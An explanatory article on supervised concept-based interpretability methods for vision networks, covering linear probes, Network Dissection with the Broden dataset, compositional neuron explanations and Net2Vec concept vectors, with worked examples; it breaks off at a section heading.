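# Supervised concept-based explanations of vision networks, and the concept labels they need

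## Concepts, activations and kinds of labels

Supervised concept-based explanation methods test whether and how a trained vision network represents a concept. A person chooses the concept, such as "striped" or "wheel", and runs the test with images labelled for it. A concept here is any property that people can name and point to in images. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, lists scenes, whole objects (person), parts of objects (head, leg), materials (wooden), textures (striped) and colours (green).

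The concepts of most interest are usually ones that the network does not output. A pedestrian detector outputs pedestrians, which doesn't show whether any part of the network corresponds to a leg. This matters to anyone who has to argue that the detector is safe. An auditor might want to check a rule such as Schwalbe's example, that eyes usually belong to a movable object, and would first have to find "eye" inside the network.

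### From an image to activation maps

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a sequence of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. The network places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each input number by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero. Then it shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation. The totals, arranged by position, form a new grid called the filter's activation map for that image. High numbers mark where the input resembled the pattern in the filter's weights. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 maps, one per channel, and the next layer takes all of them as its input.

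Deeper layers produce more maps, and each map is coarser. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the shapes for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 512 maps of 28 × 28 cells, then 1,024 maps of 14 × 14, and finally 2,048 maps of 7 × 7. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map therefore corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although its value depends on a wider area. Because the cells keep the layout of the photograph, a researcher can enlarge a map to the photograph's size and lay it on top to compare the channel with a hand-drawn outline.

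Vision transformers, the other main design, do not produce maps in this form. They cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and process the patches as a sequence. Each patch can draw on every other, with weights that the network computes afresh for each image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, recover maps by putting each patch's output back in the patch's original position. They drop any entries that belong to no patch (many transformers have one for classifying the whole image), then treat the first number of every patch as the first channel's map, the second as the second channel's, and so on. These maps align only approximately with the image, since a patch's numbers may by then include information from distant parts of it.

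### What pixel-importance maps leave open

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance to the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs whose heatmaps differ in how brightly the ears light up. These heatmaps don't show how much ears matter to the network when it classifies cats in general. Each one covers a single picture, so a person has to compare many of them and generalise by eye, and the method offers no way to query ears specifically. Even when an ear is bright, the heatmap doesn't show whether its shape, fur or colour mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels.

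Kim and colleagues also tested heatmaps against a known answer. They trained networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart in photographs with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty people recruited online looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was a small study of two heatmap methods on an artificial task, and the researchers were proposing an alternative, so the figure should not be generalised to all heatmaps. The complaint behind the study persists, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues,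 2026) still starts from the difficulty of linking important pixels to meaningful concepts.

A concept-based explanation is a claim about a named property, such as that a network's "zebra" score rises with stripes, and it often covers a whole class of images. The best-known methods of this kind are Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, and Net2Vec and TCAV, which followed soon after. All three are post-hoc, meaning that they examine an already trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, developers use human concept labels to train the units of one layer to predict named concepts, and the model computes its final answer from those predictions. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, consider this approach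 hard to scale because of the labelling.

Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV are also supervised, because a person supplies the concept. Unsupervised methods search for patterns that recur in a network's activations, and a person then decides what each pattern is, if it can be named. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) places ACE and CRAFT in this group and contrasts them with TCAV, which uses user-defined concepts. A supervised method can only test for concepts that somebody thought of, while an unsupervised one may never find the concept that an auditor cares about. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using both.

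### Linear probes

Most supervised methods use linear probes. A researcher runs labelled images through a trained network, records one layer's activations for each image, and trains a separate linear classifier to predict the label from those activations. For a single concept, the classifier computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. It predicts that the concept is present when the result is above zero. Training adjusts only w and b, so the network stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network that take readings without affecting it.

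If the probe does well on images it was not trained on, the concept is decodable from that layer. The probe's weight vector w has one entry per activation, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activations, the direction in which the probe's score for the concept rises fastest. Weights used this way are called a concept vector.

Alain and Bengio placed probes at different depths of ResNet-50 and trained them to predict the network's own object classes. The error was 99 per cent on the raw pixels, 77 per cent about halfway through and 31 per cent at the last layer they probed, and it fell at almost every step. A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract. Whether a probe can decode information thus depends on its format as well as its presence,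 which is one reason to be careful with negative results. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a failed probe as poor evidence that the information is absent.

A good probe score does not by itself mean that training taught the network the concept. On a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probes could cut the error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent while the network still had its random initial weights. An untrained copy of the same network is therefore a sensible baseline.

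The usual reason for restricting the probe to a linear classifier is that a more powerful probe may learn features that the network does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) collects this argument from the literature on language models. Even a linear probe can overfit if it has too many inputs. The last maps of ResNet-50 hold 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations, just over 100,000, and a classifier with that many weights can separate a few hundred images under almost any labelling. Alain and Bengio averaged each map into a single number before fitting their ResNet-50 probes, which leaves 2,048 numbers but discards all information about where features appeared in the image.

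Another option is to give the probe the values of all the channels at one cell position at a time and have it decide whether the concept is there. This keeps the location, but training the probe then requires a label for every position instead of one for the whole image.

### Four kinds of label

In a photograph of a cyclist on a street, the concept "bicycle" can be labeled in several ways. An image-level label records only that the picture shows a bicycle. A bounding box gives the corners of a rectangle around the bicycle, which inevitably includes some road between the wheels and part of the rider. Keypoints give the coordinates of chosen spots, such as the two hubs and the saddle, but not the bicycle's full extent. A concept mask marks all the pixels that belong to the bicycle, and only those.

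Detailed labels are easy to convert into less detailed ones. A program can compute a box from a mask, and any of the location labels implies "yes, there is a bicycle". Schwalbe describes methods that predict the centre points of object parts and obtain their training labels from existing masks. Adding detail takes new work by a person or another model.

Some concepts, such as "rainy" in a street scene, apply to the whole image and have no outline to draw. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used 1,189 concepts from BRODEN, the labelled image collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection. All of these concepts had image-level labels, but only 682 had masks, because BRODEN labels scenes and textures for the image as a whole.

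The labels a method needs depend on what it tries to reproduce. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) expresses the methods' common aim as finding an extractor e such that e(h(x)) ≈ c(x), where h(x) stands for the activations that image x produces and c is the concept, a function that assigns each image a value between 0 and 1. The labels supply the values of c. Image-level labels are enough if the method reproduces one value per image, but if it reproduces a value for each position, the labels have to mark where the concept lies.

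| Method | What it matches to the label | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One channel's activation map, stretched to image size | Concept masks |
| Net2Vec, segmentation variant | A weighted combination of channels at each position | Concept masks |
| Net2Vec, classification variant | A weighted combination of each channel's average over the image | Image-level labels |
| TCAV | All of a layer's activations for the image at once | Image-level labels |

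All supervised concept-based methods need labelled examples of some kind, but not all of them need masks. The labelling can be modest. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues collected thirty pictures per concept from an image search engine. The literature can easily give the impression that masks are always required. In the outlook of *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe calls the need for "richly and densely annotated data" a challenge common to all types of supervised concept analysis and gives BRODEN as the example, but her comparison tables list TCAV and several of its relatives as working from classification labels. Mikriukov and colleagues write that their mask-based method inherits its data problem from earlier supervised methods, and they include TCAV among these, although their introduction correctly states that TCAV works at the level of the image.

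Image-level labels take less work to produce than labels that mark where a concept is, but Schwalbe notes that it is hard to locate a concept in an image from image-level labels alone, even with heatmaps.

### Decodable, located, used

Suppose a network sorts street photographs into "city" and "village", and a researcher wants to know about bicycles. A probe trained on image-level labels can test whether the concept is decodable from a given layer. It can't show where in the image the layer registers the concept, because a probe that sees the whole image may be relying on cycle lanes and bicycle racks, which tend to appear in the same photographs as bicycles. A probe that works position by position produces a map, and comparing the map with a mask shows whether the high values fall on the bicycle or on the rack. Neither probe shows whether the network's output depends on the concept, since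 the layer could carry a clear and accurately located signal for "bicycle" that has no effect on the choice between city and village.

The inference that most often goes wrong is that a network uses information because it can be decoded from a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between the availability of information and its causal use. *Representation in large language models* partly closes this gap by arguing that if a probe no more complex than the network itself can decode the information, later layers could in principle use it too, though this doesn't show that they do. These works deal largely with language models, but the argument doesn't depend on whether the input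 is text or an image.

Showing that a network's output depends on a concept requires measuring that output. In TCAV, Kim and colleagues calculate how a class score responds when the activations shift slightly along the concept vector, and they report this sensitivity separately from the accuracy of the concept classifier. TCAV does not show where the concept appears in the image. Network Dissection and the segmentation variant of Net2Vec test whether a concept is decodable and where it registers, but they do not measure its effect on the output. Some later methods address both location and effect. *CE-FAM* (2025) identifies an image region and a contribution to the prediction for each concept, and the maps of Elisha and colleagues are also meant to show where a concept appears and how it contributes.

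## Network Dissection: matching single channels to masks

Mask-based work began with an attempt to name the individual channels of a network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well each channel of a trained convolutional network outlined each concept in a large collection of labelled images, and named the channel after the concept it outlined best. This requires no training, only running the labelled images through the network.

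### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues wanted to test for simple concepts such as colours as well as complex ones such as objects, so they merged five existing datasets into Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". The scene labels came from ADE, the object labels from ADE and Pascal-Context, the part labels from ADE and Pascal-Part, the material labels from OpenSurfaces, and the texture labels from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program generated the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

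| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Marked pixels |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. The rows of the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some names belong to more than one category.

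When merging the labels, the researchers combined synonyms, dropped position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also left out labels with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, if Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black".

The whole-image labels for scenes and textures affect many results. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applied Network Dissection to ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and most of the resulting labels were scenes. A channel labeled "bedroom" matches a set of photographs rather than a region within them, so the label gives no information about location.

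### From activation map to label

For one channel k and one concept c, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the channel's activation map for each.
2. Pool the values from every position in every map, and find the threshold T that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed. Each channel has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks, filling in the values between cells by interpolation.
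4. Turn the enlarged map into a yes-or-no mask M by marking the pixels that reach T.
5. Compare M with the concept mask L across the dataset, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels that are in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels that are in at least one. Each count is summed over the images before dividing. Suppose there are two images of dogs. In the first, a channel's mask and the dog mask share 30 pixels and together cover 200. In the second, they share 10 and cover 300. The IoU is (30 + 10) / (200 + 300) = 40/500 = 0.08.

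Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so this one would be a dog detector. False alarms lower the score. If the channel also marks 100 pixels in a third image that has no dog, the union grows to 600 and the IoU falls to 0.067. The third image counts only if it has a label of the same category as "dog" (object), because some of the source collections never labelled objects, so a missing dog label there doesn't show that the image has no dog. When a channel passes the cut-off for several concepts, it gets the name of the highest-scoring one.

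### Why the cut-off is so low

The threshold in step 2 limits how high the IoU can go, so an overlap of 4 per cent can be close to the maximum. A channel's mask covers about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a concept fills 10 per cent of them, a channel that fires only inside the concept has an intersection of 0.5 per cent and a union of 10 per cent, so the highest possible IoU is 0.5/10 = 0.05. The limit is 0.5 for a concept that fills 1 per cent of the pixels. For one that fills more than 12.5 per cent, it is below 0.04, so no channel could count as a detector for that concept. These limits are approximate, mainly because the sums run over a subset of the images, in which a channel may fire on more or less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels.

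Colours come close to this limit. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of pixels and its IoU can't go much above 0.055.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a chapter sceptical of claims that networks store concepts in single channels, objects that Bau and colleagues never explained their cut-off of 0.04. This objection is fair, because a score of 0.05 is nearly perfect for a concept that fills a tenth of the pixels and poor for a rare one, yet a single cut-off treats the two alike. The chapter also reads their best scores, around 0.3, as a match of only 30 per cent. That reading is too harsh, since a channel that fires entirely inside a concept filling 1.7 per cent of the pixels would also score about 0.3. Bau and colleagues reported in their original paper that changing the cut-off affects how many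 channels count as detectors but not how the networks rank against each other. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the name of any one channel.

The 0.5 per cent threshold is also a choice, and Zhou and colleagues tested others. With looser thresholds, more channels received general labels such as colours and textures. One channel that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both had "brown" as their best match. This is partly because a channel that fires on 4 per cent of the pixels can overlap much better with a common colour than one that fires on 0.5 per cent. The researchers preferred the tight threshold because it brings out what is specific to each channel, though it ignores nearly all of the channel's activity.

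### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the labels. The network was AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of place. For each channel, raters looked at fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and said whether a word or phrase described most of the patches. Some of these labels came from Network Dissection and others from people.

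| Layer | Channels included | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only channels for which raters had already accepted a human description. This excludes 62 channels at conv5, and these are probably the hardest to label correctly. Zhou and colleagues also report that at conv5 raters accepted 86 per cent of the scene labels and 75 per cent of the object labels, but only 39 per cent of the texture labels.

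Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures could match a good description for only a minority of the channels there. The same problem appears at conv4, where people described one channel as responding to horizontal lines but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

A channel's label can also look wrong even when its IoU is high. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a channel in ResNet-18 whose high-scoring concepts include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", although the images that activate it most don't look much like any of these. Several show the ocean, but the channel's IoU for that concept is 0. This is a single example, but it is a good reason to look at a channel's top images before relying on its label.

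The labels are more useful when counted across a layer. Bau and colleagues summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts became common at conv5. Networks trained to recognise places had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a place contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on places, one channel that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. They acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

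### The rotation experiment

Earlier research had found that random mixtures of channels were as easy to interpret as the channels themselves. If so, naming single channels would be arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's conv5, whose 256 channels give 256 numbers at each position in the image, which define a point in 256-dimensional space. They randomly rotated that space, so that each new "channel" was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and then ran Network Dissection on the new channels.

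The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced it more. The rotation preserved all the layer's information because it is reversible. A network that undoes it before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet twice, reaching 51.7 per cent accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9 per cent on unrotated ones.

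This is good evidence that single channels match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. It also shows that interpretability is distinct from accuracy, since two layers can support the same predictions even when one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

Network Dissection compared channels only with random directions, so it doesn't show that channels are the best directions to examine. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) tried to learn a better rotation without concept labels, by looking for directions such that only a few respond strongly at any one position. When labelled using Broden, the new directions scored higher than the original channels. Part of the gain may come from the thresholds, which were learned for the new directions but set by the 0.5 per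 cent rule for the channels. Still, a concept can lie along a mixture of channels, a possibility that Net2Vec explores.

The rotation experiment also does not test whether the network uses the concepts. The 2023 chapter cites a follow-up study in which removing channels reduced accuracy on the affected classes by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. It also reports that up to 37 channels in a ResNet match "airplane", and concludes from this that removing all 37 would probably do little harm. That inference is weak because, if the channels carry similar information, removing any one of them would do little harm even if the network depended heavily on the group.

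### Logical combinations of masks

Network Dissection gives each channel one name, even if the channel responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the thresholds and the IoU score but replaces the single concept with a logical formula. Since masks are grids of yes-or-no values, a program can combine them pixel by pixel. The mask for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" marks every pixel labeled water or river but not blue.

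There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, then scores the results and keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

For the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, the average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

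Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69 per cent had a formula with a coherent meaning and 31 per cent were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts.

They also used the formulas to predict the network's mistakes. The channel for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same error. The cases were hand-picked, but they connect a channel's label to the network's output, which the IoU alone does not do.

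The rise in IoU may partly reflect the longer formulas, which give the search more ways to fit the same activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that length alone can inflate the score, and their study also shows that a high IoU can mean little. They divided all of each channel's non-zero activations, rather than only the top 0.5 per cent, into five ranges from weakest to strongest, and searched for a three-concept formula for each. The weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest. But its formulas were mostly lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit well because they cover so much of every image. The search produced the same kind of formula for untrained networks.

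The stronger ranges were more informative. Weaker activations often matched general surroundings such as buildings or sky, while stronger ones matched more specific objects within them. One channel matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. The researchers counted about 85 per cent of channels as responding to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, though they admit the count is subjective. Their test is stricter than Mu and Andreas's because a channel passes only if all five of its formulas are related. The extra detail also makes the explanations harder to read, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) criticizes them for using 15 concepts per channel that interact in complicated ways.

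Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards candidates early and never returns to them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula for 9 per cent of the channels in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. For the ResNet channels where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

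Two explanations with the same IoU can differ in how well the data supports them. Beam search described one channel as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the channel responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. Broden has no image of a ball pit in a dining room, so the data can't test that exception. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but limits the exception to flowers, where Broden has images to support it.

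### Concepts that Broden lacks

Formulas extend what Network Dissection can express, but they are built from the same masks. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such explanations, notes that both methods need segmentation masks and apply mainly to convolutional networks. Later versions can take the masks from a segmentation model instead of people.

A missing label can leave a channel with a misleading name or no name at all. Mu and Andreas found a channel with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". From the images, they concluded that it responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for these, so the search approximated the concept by combining labels for objects that have them. Mu and Andreas caution against treating the lack of an explanation as proof that a network does not represent a concept.

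Bau and colleagues had stated in their original paper that a channel will not score well if it matches a concept that people would understand but that is absent from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. They add that a channel for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may also go unrecognised because it covers too little of the "chair" mask to pass the cut-off.

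## Net2Vec: learning a concept vector from masks

The rotation experiment in Network Dissection showed that single channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, but it did not test mixtures chosen to fit a particular concept. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi learned such a mixture for each concept. They gave each channel in a layer a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the layer's activation maps outlines the concept as well as possible. These weights form the concept vector.

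Net2Vec argues that single channels are unlikely to be enough to represent every concept a network uses. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 channels, and a network may need to represent many more concepts than that to interpret a complicated scene. If so, it has to represent some of them by combinations of channels. This argument is only suggestive, because a network trained on a limited set of classes may not represent everything that people can name.

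Single channels can also look more reliable than they are. Researchers often illustrate a channel with the images that activate it most, which leaves out the many images that contain the concept but activate the channel only weakly. When Fong and Vedaldi scored images one at a time, the best single channel for "dog" or "train" had an IoU of 0 on many of them, usually because no activation passed the threshold. The top images can also make a channel look less reliable than it is. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* lists the images that most activated the best channel for "train", and the first image of a train is 27th.

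### Learning the weights

The segmentation variant turns each channel's activation map A_k(x) into ones and zeros, using the same 0.5 per cent threshold T_k as Network Dissection. It then computes a value for every position:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here w_k is the weight for channel k, and 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted mask if its value is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero. The same weights apply at every position in every image, so a concept vector for conv5 has only 256 entries.

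Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on a training set and reported the IoU on separate validation images. For the single-channel baseline, they likewise chose the best channel for each concept on the training images and scored it on the validation images. Network Dissection had not split the data this way. The comparison covered the 682 Broden concepts that have masks.

Net2Vec uses the same summed IoU score as Network Dissection, but sums only over images that contain the concept. If a vector for "dog" also fires on cats, its score does not drop when it marks a cat in a photograph without a dog. Training also uses only images that contain the concept, so the weights learn to separate dogs from their surroundings.

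### A worked example

In an example image of four pixels, the concept covers the first three. A layer has three channels, and the table shows at which pixels each channel passes its threshold.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Channel A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Channel B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Channel C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
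| Weighted sum, w = (2, 2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | |
| After the sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | |
| Predicted mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Channels A and B each cover part of the concept, so neither can score above 2/3 alone, but together they cover all of it. Channel C never fires on the concept, and Network Dissection would not use it here, but its negative weight helps by moving pixel 4 clearly below the cut-off. Without channel C, the weighted sum at pixel 4 would be zero and the pixel's value would be exactly 0.5.

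Net2Vec combines several channels to reproduce one concept mask, whereas Mu and Andreas use logical formulas that combine several concept masks to describe one channel.

### The loss function

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the predicted masks improve. For an image x with concept mask L, Net2Vec adds up the following over all pixels and then averages over the images:

loss = −[ α · M · L + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L) ]

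The formula in the original paper is missing a bracket. The version shown here, derived from the source code, comes from *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020).

The weight α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 1 per cent of the image on average, each concept pixel gets a weight of 0.99 and each background pixel 0.01. Without this weighting, an empty mask would classify 99 per cent of the pixels correctly, and training could converge to it. In the worked example, the concept covers three quarters of the image, so α is 0.25. The loss is −0.75 when the concept vector's weights are all zero, about −1.35 when they are (2, 2, −2), and can't go below −1.5.

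Fong and Vedaldi call this a binary cross-entropy loss, but standard binary cross-entropy uses log M and log(1 − M) in place of M and 1 − M. The logarithms matter most for pixels that the current weights badly misclassify. For example, if a concept pixel's weighted sum is −6, M is about 0.0025, and standard cross-entropy pushes the weighted sum upwards about 400 times as strongly as Net2Vec's loss does. With Net2Vec's loss, a pixel that starts out badly wrong may therefore stay wrong.

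Without the logarithms, the loss is also no longer convex, as Mikriukov and colleagues point out. Gradually reducing a convex loss leads towards its lowest value from any starting point. With Net2Vec's loss, training can get stuck at a higher value, and the result can depend on where training starts and when it stops. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the loss so that their method would stay comparable with Net2Vec. They found that starting from zero weights and training for 50 epochs (passes through the data) reduced the problem.

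Schwalbe and Schels compared several losses on a small traffic-sign classifier, using the digit "3" on speed-limit signs as the concept. They averaged the IoU over ten runs, both with and without first training the weights on the simpler task of classifying whether a window contains the digit.

| Loss | IoU without pretraining | IoU with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from Net2Vec's code | 0.016 | 0.313 |
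| Standard cross-entropy | 0.094 | 0.473 |
| Based directly on IoU | 0.325 | 0.264 |

The starting weights made a large difference for Net2Vec's loss, as expected, but also for cross-entropy, so convexity does not fully explain the effect. The experiment also differed from Net2Vec in predicting the centre of the digit from a window of 3 × 4 cells. Schwalbe and Schels needed the larger window because the lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same, so a rule that uses one cell at a time may be unable to tell the digits apart.

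Net2Vec performed worst on parts of objects. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, confirmed that its average IoU for parts is below 0.05 and noted that a mask marking every pixel can score as high. The weighting in the loss may be partly responsible. For a concept that fills 1 per cent of the image, correctly marking one more concept pixel lowers the loss as much as wrongly marking 99 background pixels raises it. Training can therefore favour masks that extend far beyond the object, even though their IoU is very low.

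Schwalbe improved the results with a loss that measures overlap directly (Dice loss), a different optimiser, smaller batches and a higher learning rate. She also left out the thresholds T_k, which require holding the whole dataset's activations in memory at once, and found no effect on performance.

Even a suitable loss may not give a unique concept vector. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), one of several later works that build on Net2Vec's approach, reports that repeated runs for one concept produce different vectors. If a layer separates a concept cleanly from its background, many slightly different boundaries fit between them. The paper's remedy is to scale the vectors from several runs to the same length and average them.

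### Learning from image-level labels

The classification variant of Net2Vec predicts whether an image contains the concept at all. It averages each channel's activation map over all positions and combines the averages:

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k(x)) )

The constant b shifts the cut-off, and the result is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The program uses the activations without thresholding them, and training uses real cross-entropy. Fong and Vedaldi sampled images with and without the concept equally often in training, and measured accuracy on a balanced validation set, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

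Because this variant needs no masks, it could also cover Broden's scenes and textures. But averaging can make small things hard to detect. AlexNet's conv5 maps have 13 × 13 cells, so a channel with an activation of 10 in one cell and 0 in the other 168 averages only 0.06.

### How the label shapes the vector

Both variants produce one weight per channel, so their vectors for the same concept and layer can be compared directly. Fong and Vedaldi looked at which other concepts had the most similar vectors. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

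| Concept | Closest vectors, learned from masks | Closest vectors, learned from image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73), ear (0.72), tail (0.72) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52), nose (0.47), torso (0.44) |
| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |
| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62), balcony (0.56) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54), hovel (0.54) |

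The concepts closest to "dog" are similar-looking animals when the vectors are learned from masks, but parts of a dog when they are learned from image-level labels. "House" is close to "building" with masks and to "path" with image-level labels. Both variants use the same network and layer, so the differences come from the labels and how each variant uses them.

An image-level label doesn't distinguish a dog from other things that regularly appear in photographs of dogs, such as carpets. Most images with a visible muzzle or paw also show an animal, so the positive examples for "muzzle", "paw" and "animal" overlap heavily and the three vectors end up similar. Images of cats without dogs count as negative examples for "dog", which pushes the vectors for "dog" and "cat" apart. A mask does separate the dog from the carpet, but the segmentation variant trains only on images that contain the concept,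 so it has few occasions to learn the difference between dogs and cats. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the choice of negative examples as to the level of detail in the labels.

The contrast is also less clean than the top two neighbours suggest, because "muzzle", "ear" and "tail" come just behind "cat" in the list learned from masks. Other results still support the contrast. In Fong and Vedaldi's two-dimensional plot of the vectors, all the animals were close together when the vectors were learned from masks. When they were learned from image-level labels, outdoor animals (sheep, cows and horses) were separate from indoor ones (cats and dogs), and birds were near aeroplanes. When Fong and Vedaldi clustered the vectors, "mountain" was grouped with "rock" and "cliff" using masks, but with "water", "boat" and "sea" using image-level labels.

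A concept vector learned from image-level labels can partly represent the setting where the concept usually appears. An auditor who uses such a vector for "boat" might be measuring the network's response to open water. Masks reduce this risk but don't remove it, because activations inside the object's outline can carry information from the surroundings.

### Adding and subtracting concepts

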